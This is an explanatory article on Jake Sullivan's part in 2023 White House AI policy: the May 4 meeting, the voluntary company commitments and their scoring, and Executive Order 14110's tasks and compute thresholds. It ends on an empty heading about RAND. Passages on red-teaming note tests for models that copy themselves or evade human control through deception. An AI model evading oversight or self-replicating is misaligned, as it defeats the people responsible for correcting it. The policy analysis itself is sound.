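# Jake Sullivan's part in the 2023 White House AI agenda and Executive Order 14110

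## What was Sullivan's job, and who ran AI policy in the 2023 White House?

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. In 2023 he was one of several senior officials who worked out how the government should respond to rapid advances in artificial intelligence. Their work led to voluntary safety commitments from AI companies that summer and, on October 30, to Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks. Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff, led the policy effort. Sullivan represented national security concerns, and in the order Biden told him and Reed to prepare a further directive on AI for the defence and intelligence agencies.

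### The office and its documents

The national security adviser is the president's chief aide on foreign and defence policy. The post's title in legal texts is Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs. The adviser does not run a department or need Senate confirmation. The adviser's power comes from closeness to the president and from directing the work of the National Security Council (NSC) staff. These White House staff collect the views of the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and others, and turn them into options for the president.

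Sullivan took a broad view of the job. In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast, he said he had tried to combine the approaches of two predecessors: Brent Scowcroft, who brokered debates fairly, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had a theory of world politics and pushed it. He thought the adviser should also argue for domestic industrial policy, for example on computer chips, and he set up a new NSC directorate for technology and national security. He had to divide his time between this work and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the war in Ukraine and several crises in the Middle East. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, judged that AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's portfolio for most of the four years.

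Two kinds of presidential document matter here. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. A national security memorandum is a directive to the departments and agencies that deal with defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Biden signed the one on AI in October 2024, and Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, presented it as the country's first strategy for using AI, and managing its risks, in national security. (APNSA abbreviates his formal title.)

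A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable level of its time. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, explained why these models matter at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank (*International AI Policy*, 2024 transcript). The Defense Department had used AI for decades, but mostly systems that learned one narrow task. Frontier models handle many tasks, and private companies pay for them. The government had funded nuclear technology, radar and the early internet, so officials understood those inventions and could steer them. With frontier AI, Buchanan said, the government had very little control over what companies released.

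### Why AI became urgent

The pace changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Anyone with a laptop could now produce fluent text and working code. *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023), an Associated Press report, listed fears about the new tools, including layoffs and fake videos that could undermine elections. Biden also believed the government had acted too late on social media. In another Associated Press report, carried by Fortune (2023), his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

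### Who did what

Reed was in charge of AI strategy and led the work on the executive order, according to Politico Magazine's profile of him. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published after the signing, is consistent with that account. It announced that Reed would convene the White House AI Council, which brought together top officials from across the government.

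Zients, the chief of staff, pushed the work forward. In June 2023 the White House told Boak that Zients's office was developing federal actions on AI for the coming weeks. Buchanan later said in the CSIS conversation that the government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something. Buchanan worked in Zients's office by then, so he had reason to think well of it, but the order did go from planning to signature within months.

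Arati Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and was Biden's science adviser. She holds a doctorate in applied physics and had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden ChatGPT, according to Levy's WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites a White House official who said a ChatGPT demonstration took place in April, with AI-made pictures of Biden and his dog and faked videos of the president. The two accounts may describe the same session. By August, Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) described her as an expert Biden turned to with questions about AI.

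The White House (2023) placed Sullivan in this group on at least one day. It listed him, under his legal title, among the ten officials who met four AI company chiefs on May 4. Reed, Zients and Prabhakar also attended, along with the commerce secretary and the heads of domestic and economic policy. The list doesn't record what Sullivan said.

Sullivan shared responsibility even for the security side of the work. After a Cabinet meeting in the autumn, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead in developing national security recommendations on AI, Landers and Barr reported. Biden himself was unusually interested in the work. His meeting to review the final order was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, according to Fortune. Much of this account of Biden's involvement came from White House aides, who had reason to present him as engaged.

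### The staff who did the detailed work

Buchanan is the best-documented of the specialists. He was a Georgetown University professor who had written on AI and computer security. He joined the White House in 2021 and served as director for technology and national security on the NSC staff, which put him under Sullivan. He became special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024).

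At some point Buchanan also moved out of Sullivan's organisation. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he recalled a later role with the chief of staff's office "and the domestic side", where he had more control. He linked that role to a hiring drive in 2023 and 2024 that probably brought more than a thousand people into federal agencies. He gave no date for the move, but the hiring suggests it came in 2023. If so, the main AI specialist in the White House was working for Zients and Reed's side while officials drafted the order.

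Tarun Chhabra stayed on the security side as the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, running the directorate that Sullivan had created. Buchanan names him first in a small group, with Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Their main early product was the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, held a more senior NSC post than Chhabra, but Buchanan does not list her in the early group.

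Buchanan is also the best source on how Sullivan worked with these people. He told ChinaTalk that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" at a time when few others in government cared about AI. He credited Sullivan, Reed and the president with protecting the team "at every turn", and said that part of his own value was explaining the technology to those three. This is praise from a former subordinate, and its most specific part concerns the chip controls of 2021 and 2022, but it does show that Sullivan already had an AI policy, aimed at China, before the rest of the White House needed one.

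### The direct evidence on Sullivan

Reed ran AI meetings in the West Wing's Roosevelt Room, which were scheduled three times a week. Sullivan attended regularly, according to the Politico Magazine profile. Boak partly supports this account, reporting that the White House said in June 2023 that top officials were meeting on AI two to three times a week, though it named none of them. Regular attendance was a real commitment of time for a national security adviser in the second year of the war in Ukraine.

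Press reports also connect Sullivan with Barack Obama's advice on the order. Biden and Obama discussed AI by telephone and over lunch in June 2023. At Biden's request, Obama then joined several conversations about new rules with Zients, Reed and Sullivan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's* (2023). Both presidents' offices confirmed to the newspaper that Obama had been helping to shape AI policy. Landers and Barr, who relied on aides, give much the same account but do not mention Sullivan. An Obama aide told them that Obama had pressed AI companies on bias and discrimination as well as national security, so Sullivan's presence does not mean that the conversations were mainly about security.

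Sullivan gave his own account in the summer of 2025, about a week after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that as adviser he had met the leaders of all the frontier AI labs, as well as investors, academics and technologists sceptical of AI. Early in his time in the post, demonstrations of language models had impressed him more than descriptions had. He told ChinaTalk that senior people from the labs came to the White House to present what their systems could do, where they were heading and what worried them.

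None of these meetings has a date. Sullivan never mentions 2023 in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He mentions the executive order only once, when he praises the Trump plan for reviving one of the order's proposals, on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which he credits to "the Biden administration". When he describes his own work on AI, he talks about the 2024 memorandum, the chip controls and a dialogue with China on AI risk. He did say that he had been working on AI every day while seldom using the tools himself. Daily work is hard to reconcile with Labenz's "relatively small part", unless it was brief or came mostly in the later years. Buchanan supports the detail about the tools, recalling that White House staff had no access to chatbots on government computers for nearly the whole term.

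### How he judged the uncertainty

Experts disagreed sharply about how fast AI would improve, and Sullivan did not try to settle the question. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had treated transformative AI within a couple of years as a distinct possibility, and that policy had to rest on that assumption, though he did not think it was certain to arrive even by 2030. He told ChinaTalk that his method was to have people with opposing views debate a question until they had identified exactly where they disagreed. He also thought that officials gave too much weight to classified material, because most of the useful information about technology was public.

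He sorts the risks and opportunities into four groups: security, the economy, society, and existential questions, such as whether humans could lose control of superintelligent machines. The security risks include small groups using cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a rival state suddenly gaining a military advantage. For each concrete risk, he thinks government should act if it can take a step that would reduce the risk, and otherwise hold off. He called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" but insisted he took them seriously.

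Labenz objected that this ordering depends on having time. If a company set off runaway progress within two or three years, a government that had started with the easier problems might never reach the hardest one. Sullivan answered that work on near-term dangers would build the tools and consensus needed for the extreme case. That is true only if the skills carry over, and he gave no example of this happening. The exchange also took place in 2025, and *AI 2027*, the forecast of runaway progress they discussed, did not exist when Biden signed the order. The interview is therefore better evidence of Sullivan's temperament than of any position he argued in the Roosevelt Room.

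### Competing concerns

Participants disagree about what drove the policy, and their answers tend to reflect their jobs. In an Associated Press interview for the report in Fortune, Reed talked about fakes and fraud. Biden had seen false images of himself and had learned that three seconds of recorded speech were enough to clone a voice. He worried about older Americans taking calls from a machine that sounded like a relative, and he made labelling AI-generated material a priority. At Camp David, Reed and Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about".

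Civil rights and labour groups, allies of the Democratic White House, pressed it to pay attention to harms AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union met officials to ask them to hold the technology industry accountable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told reporters that police and border agencies posed one of the hardest problems inside the government. Facial recognition works unevenly across racial groups, and police who relied on it had made mistaken arrests, so civil rights concerns conflicted with the government's own security work.

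Sullivan's former colleagues gave a different account in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published two days before Sullivan left office, reported that every background conversation with Biden's top aides came back to China, and that nothing else mattered, in the columnists' paraphrase. The aides are anonymous and were speaking about the whole term, so the column is weak evidence about 2023, though it fits the chip controls. Sullivan said on the record in the same column that he was not "an AI doomer" and that thinking about downside risk was his job.

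Sullivan also heard the economic argument from outside the government. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, complained that Biden officials wanted to leave AI in the hands of a few large companies and might stifle start-ups. Sullivan remembered a friendlier conversation, in which Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should also care whether the world's AI applications ran on American technology. Sullivan called that "a very fair point". Andreessen was describing talks in 2024, and there is less public evidence of an economic side to the 2023 debate. That evidence consists of the economic officials on the May 4 list and the administration's stated wish to protect AI's potential for growth.

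Buchanan denied that these aims were at odds. The moderator at CSIS relayed a panellist's view that the executive order and the 2024 memorandum read like the work of two administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. He argued that safety standards had let trains run faster and would do the same for AI. But he also said the order covered health care, hiring, housing and public safety, with "some national security, but not a ton".

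## What did the White House ask of the AI companies, and what did they promise?

Almost six months before Biden signed the executive order, the White House met with the leading AI companies and asked them to accept some limits voluntarily. This led to a written list of eight commitments.

### The meeting of May 4, 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met four chief executives in the Roosevelt Room: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent, Alphabet. TechCentral (2023) reported that the invitation said Biden expected companies to make their products safe before releasing them. Biden dropped in on the talks, which lasted more than an hour, according to McCabe's New York Times report, *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*.

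Besides Sullivan, Reed, Zients and Prabhakar, the officials were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Susan Rice, who ran domestic policy; Lael Brainard, who ran economic policy; Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to Biden; and Stuart Delery, the White House counsel.

The official White House summary lists three main topics: the need for companies to be more transparent about their systems with policymakers and the public, ways to check that the systems were safe, secure and effective, and security against malicious actors and attacks. The last was closest to Sullivan's job. The summary doesn't attribute remarks to any individual adviser or chief executive, so the lack of any from Sullivan doesn't show that he kept quiet. The only result it records is that the chief executives agreed to keep talking.

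### From the meeting to a written text

In late April, Sullivan's deputy Anne Neuberger had met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies during a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Industry leaders had invited her. FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, which relied on an unnamed senior official, says she asked them to consider watermarking AI-generated content so that people could identify it. She also asked them to disclose more about their training data and to share what they learned about safety.

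After the May 4 meeting, the White House gave the four companies about a month to suggest rules for their industry. Reed's office then worked with them to draft a document setting out what they might accept, according to Politico Magazine's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Officials may have had such an agreement in mind from the start. In a mid-2023 interview with CyberScoop, *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats of AI*, Neuberger described the May 4 meeting as a conversation about "a set of voluntary controls".

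She also said that the White House had hosted "key firms" for classified cybersecurity briefings. Detailed discussions followed on good security practice and insider threats, such as employees who steal or leak secrets, and the government offered the companies help. A later White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions a meeting on cybersecurity that the companies requested after May 4, which was probably the same event. The briefings are the clearest contribution Sullivan's organisation made at this stage, though neither account says whether he took part.

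The final text included two of Neuberger's April requests, watermarking and the sharing of safety lessons. It omitted her request about training data, even though she said Harris had also raised it with the companies. The overlap doesn't prove that NSC staff shaped those passages, because watermarking already had support across government and industry.

### What the companies promised

The White House announced the commitments on July 21, eleven weeks after the meeting. Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection had joined the original four companies. All seven accepted the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains eight commitments, three of them directly related to national security.

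The companies promised to red-team major new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. Testers would examine whether a model made it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to find and exploit flaws in software. They would also check whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself, and whether it showed bias. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how the results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find and report a serious danger and still release the model without breaking its promise.

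The companies made only a weak promise to share information with the government. They agreed to "work toward" sharing what they learned about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". Nothing obliged them to give officials their test results, and mandatory reporting came only with the executive order. The one definite step they promised on information sharing was to set up or join a forum for common safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

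The companies made a more concrete promise about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The companies would limit access to employees who needed it for their work, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and store unreleased weights securely. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the announcement line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One of them, Bill Drexel, warned that newer AI companies might underestimate Chinese efforts to steal their models. Another, Tim Fist, noted that companies also had an obvious financial reason to protect files that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

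This promise covered only weights that a company had not released. Companies could still publish their weights, which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole", because others can then remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 days before the announcement, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

The remaining commitments were broader. Companies would:

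- reward outsiders who reported flaws, or include AI in their existing reward schemes;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, though not text;
- publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of major new models;
- study social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

### Which models the promises covered

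A scope clause limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. Models already on the market were therefore exempt, as was any new model that only matched the best of them. The clause left it unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of a model's release. If it meant the day of release, the red-teaming commitment would never apply to a company whose new models did not surpass the best already available.

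Fist thought there was a practical reason to start with frontier models. The seven companies included most of those able to build them, but far too many organisations could build narrower systems for the White House to get promises from them all.

On September 12 Raimondo and Zients hosted a second group of companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July clause would probably have exempted nearly everything these companies made. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any generative model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. It also added that red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only where they were relevant to a model's abilities and use, and that information sharing had to respect privacy laws and contracts.

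### The criticism and the reply

The commitments called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said history suggested that many technology companies would not "walk the walk" on a voluntary pledge. Steyer was not hostile to the people behind the pledge. Bruce Reed had worked with his organisation from 2015 to 2020 and later returned to lead its AI work, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

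Only one outside test had a date, a public exercise in August at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas (Michigan Public, 2023). Heather Frase of Georgetown University told SecurityWeek that the exercise would bring skilled and creative people to the problem "in one kind of big burst", but would probably be less thorough than a long audit.

Other critics doubted that the companies had agreed to do anything new. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the text did not explain what the promised testing would involve. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also suggested that the signatories might already be following most of the commitments.

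A White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what companies did, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The administration's main defence against critics who called the commitments toothless was speed; officials told Politico Magazine that this was what they could get in a month. The July text called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

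Speed is a fair reason for choosing promises over legislation, but a weaker excuse for their vague wording. A requirement that each company publish a progress report by a fixed date would have taken little time to draft.

### How the companies have performed

After a year, the companies' record was mixed. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, a possible precursor. In November 2024 companies were still reporting that they were working to fulfil their promises, according to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players.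 But is self-regulation enough?*

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

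The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
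| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on weight security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic gave evidence of an insider-threat programme. The study's text gives Palantir a zero, which makes the average 17%, but its tables give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and still leave weight security in last place.

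These numbers measure disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Some signatories also developed few models of their own. Most companies may have guarded their weights, but outsiders still had little means of checking nearly a year and a half after the first promises.

Other scores also need careful reading. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum just by belonging to the institute's consortium. The score for marking content is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

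Assessors could also disagree about the same company. Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's reward scheme for finding flaws excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for that commitment. OpenAI may have changed its scheme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have applied different standards, which the commitment's vague wording allowed.

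The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the September group. These scores do not establish that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which lends some support to the critics who saw little new in the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each promise, especially any changes they made because of it.

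The commitments outlasted the executive order, and the government still depends on companies' cooperation. Under a framework that the Trump administration has kept private, developers can choose to give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing on it told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined either term.

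## What did Executive Order 14110 assign to the national security adviser?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the companies made their first promises. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. The order's full text (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) names the national security adviser in eleven provisions, none of which gave Sullivan a job to carry out alone. The table lists the provisions from his strongest role to his weakest.

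| Sullivan's role | Subject | Other officials | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversees | Proposed national security memorandum on AI | Reed, jointly | 4.8 |
| Coordinates | Making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure | White House budget director, jointly | 4.3(a)(iv) |
| Coordinates | Review of agencies' rules on buying synthetic DNA | Prabhakar, jointly | 4.4(b)(iii) |
| Works with the lead official | AI diplomacy outside military and intelligence matters | Secretary of state leads | 11(a) |
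| Advises, then receives the study | AI and biological risks | Defense secretary commissions it | 4.4(a)(ii) |
| Advises | Priorities for hiring AI specialists | Prabhakar and the budget director lead | 10.2(a) |
| Receives reports | Trials of AI that finds flaws in government software | Defense and Homeland Security | 4.3(b)(iii) |
| Receives a yearly report | Tests of DNA-order screening | Homeland Security | 4.4(b)(iv) |
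| Receives a report | Labelling and detecting AI-generated content | Commerce | 4.5(a) |
| Passes a report to the president | Shortages of AI talent in defence | Defense | 10.2(h) |
| Member | White House AI Council | Reed chairs | 12(c) |

### The coordinating jobs

Of Sullivan's tasks, the one on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, could have affected private companies the most. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write AI safety guidelines for the infrastructure's owners and operators. Sullivan and the budget director then had 240 days to coordinate regulators' work on making all or suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. They could not issue regulations themselves, and the order could only encourage independent regulators to take part.

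Homeland Security published its guidelines on April 26, 2024, which put Sullivan's deadline at December 22, four weeks before Biden left office. The Stanford institute HAI tracked the order line by line and lists no result for this task. But it stopped updating the tracker in June 2024, so the blank entry is not evidence that Sullivan and the budget director did nothing.

The DNA task relied on conditions attached to research grants. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that does not check its orders could sell someone part of a dangerous virus. Prabhakar's office published a screening framework in April 2024. Agencies that fund life-science research then had 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Sullivan and Prabhakar were to coordinate a review of these requirements to make them consistent across agencies.

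About four-fifths of suppliers already did some screening, according to Bill Drexel in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The new condition put pressure on the rest, but it did not apply to buyers who took no federal money. Sullivan later credited the screening proposal to the Biden administration as a whole, although the order had assigned some of the work to his office.

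The reports sent to Sullivan kept him informed but gave him little control. The most practical reports covered trials in which the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security used AI to find weaknesses in government software. Both departments had to tell him by July 26, 2024, what they had found and fixed. Homeland Security's cyber agency had completed a trial by late April, and in May an Army spokesperson said the Defense Department was using a tool called Panoptic Junction for its own trial, according to Stanford HAI.

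The secretary of state was to work with Sullivan, Prabhakar and the president's economic adviser on diplomacy, which included persuading allies to support promises like those the American companies had made. Sullivan's seat on the AI Council was less significant, because the order named 28 members besides Reed and each could send someone else to the meetings.

### The mandate for a memorandum

Section 4.8 directed Sullivan and Reed to "oversee an interagency process" that would produce a proposed national security memorandum on AI within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. They had to get the departments to agree on a text, which only Biden could then turn into an instruction.

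The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems, which are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and similarly sensitive work, and any other military or intelligence use of AI. It also had to set out actions for the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Biden required it to address two subjects in particular.

One part of the memorandum had to cover the government's own use of AI and guide defence and intelligence agencies in its "continued adoption", so Biden had already decided that they should use it. He also wanted specific testing and risk-management practices for any use that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners.

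The memorandum also had to direct continued action against adversaries whose use of AI might threaten the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or the security of the United States and its allies.

Section 4.8 left Sullivan and Reed a good deal of discretion. It does not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command, define the "appropriate contexts" in which foreigners would get protection, or require publication.

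Section 10.1 required the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Where appropriate, agencies would have to consult the public, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, check for discrimination and let people appeal to a human. They would also have to report publicly on how they complied. Section 10.1(i) exempted AI used in national security systems from these rules and left it to the memorandum.

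The order gives no reason for the exemption, but two are likely. Federal law already put national security systems under separate rules, and the order adopted the existing legal definition of them. Many of the budget office's requirements also depended on openness, and an intelligence agency can't easily consult the public about a secret system or notify someone it is watching.

Because of the exemption, some of the uses of AI most likely to cause deaths would have no new rules under the order for at least nine months. Josh Wallin of CNAS said the order "conspicuously leaves out" much discussion of military and intelligence uses. He also noted that the Defense Department had worked on responsible AI for years and already had its own strategy, so these uses had some governance in the meantime.

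### The reporting rules went to Commerce

Section 4.2, which contained the order's strongest power over AI companies, does not mention Sullivan's office. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce had to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence on the technical details.

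Companies would have to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the companies had done about the dangers they found.

NIST, the government's standards institute, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had chosen to run for four dangers, much like those in the July 2023 commitments: biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim rule did not require them to run these tests.

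The order also did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that the order did not address what would happen if officials received a report and judged the company's safety measures inadequate.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

Under the definition, the model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its own training data), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

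The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example put loss of control into a legal definition. Sullivan later placed loss of control among the questions too imponderable to settle. In November 2023 Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of the abilities in the best models.

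Adding safeguards did not exempt a company's model from the definition. Scharre explained that extra training could easily remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous tasks, and that modifying a trained model could cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

### The thresholds

Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. Biden therefore set temporary thresholds based on computing power, and Commerce could change them later. A company had to report a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

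Under a separate threshold, owners had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that reaching that speed would take about 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023.

A cluster that just met the order's definition could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At its full theoretical speed, it would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, training would take about 29 days, and at the 30% Fist assumed, it would take nearly 39.

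At full speed, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. About 50 chips could reach it in 11.6 days. The lower threshold covered much smaller projects, which Fist thought made sense. He cited research in which scientists took an AI system built to find medicines and ran it in reverse to find harmful substances.

The general threshold was meant for future models. CNAS cites leaked information that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre estimated that the computing power behind large models doubled roughly every ten months, which would close a fivefold gap in a little under two years.

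A different rule required American cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order based this rule on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. Under the temporary test, the rule would cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the size limit. Fist pointed out that a customer could avoid the rule by training an equally powerful model on a smaller cluster for longer.

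### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. Using it to examine the safety of commercial chatbots seems to go beyond that purpose, and Stanford HAI recorded that companies, lobbyists and members of Congress resisted the reporting rules.

Commerce set out its legal case in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Act expressly allows the government to demand information for studies of industry's ability to support national defence. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, spy satellites and security software already used AI. Commerce argued that they would soon want dual-use foundation models, so the government needed to know who was building these models, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. It also needed to prepare for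 adversaries who used such models as weapons.

This is a good argument for surveying the industry, but a less convincing one for permanent reporting on products the armed forces may never buy, because similar reasoning could justify reports on almost any important technology.

In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, also called section 4 a plan to control speech and said it let officials monitor every company that was even considering an AI model. The claim about monitoring is wrong by a wide margin, since Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The claim about speech has a narrow basis in the text, because the order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "discriminatory outputs". But the four dangers on the interim list have little to do with opinions, and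 section 4.2 gave officials no power to change what a model produced.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. There are good reasons to doubt the thresholds, since computation measures the effort that went into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit misses more models over time. The order's separate biological threshold partly supports this objection, because it would be unnecessary if one number could measure danger.

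The defence of the computation limit is mostly practical. A company can estimate the computation before training starts, and officials can check the figure without judging the model's abilities. A high limit also spares small firms. In response to the concern that the limit would go out of date, Scharre pointed out that the order directed Commerce to update it.

These replies justify using computing power to decide whom to question, but they don't show that models below the threshold are safe. Because crossing the threshold led only to a report, not a ban, a crude measure did limited harm to the companies it caught. Its greater weakness was that it might miss dangerous models.

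### Did RAND write section 4?

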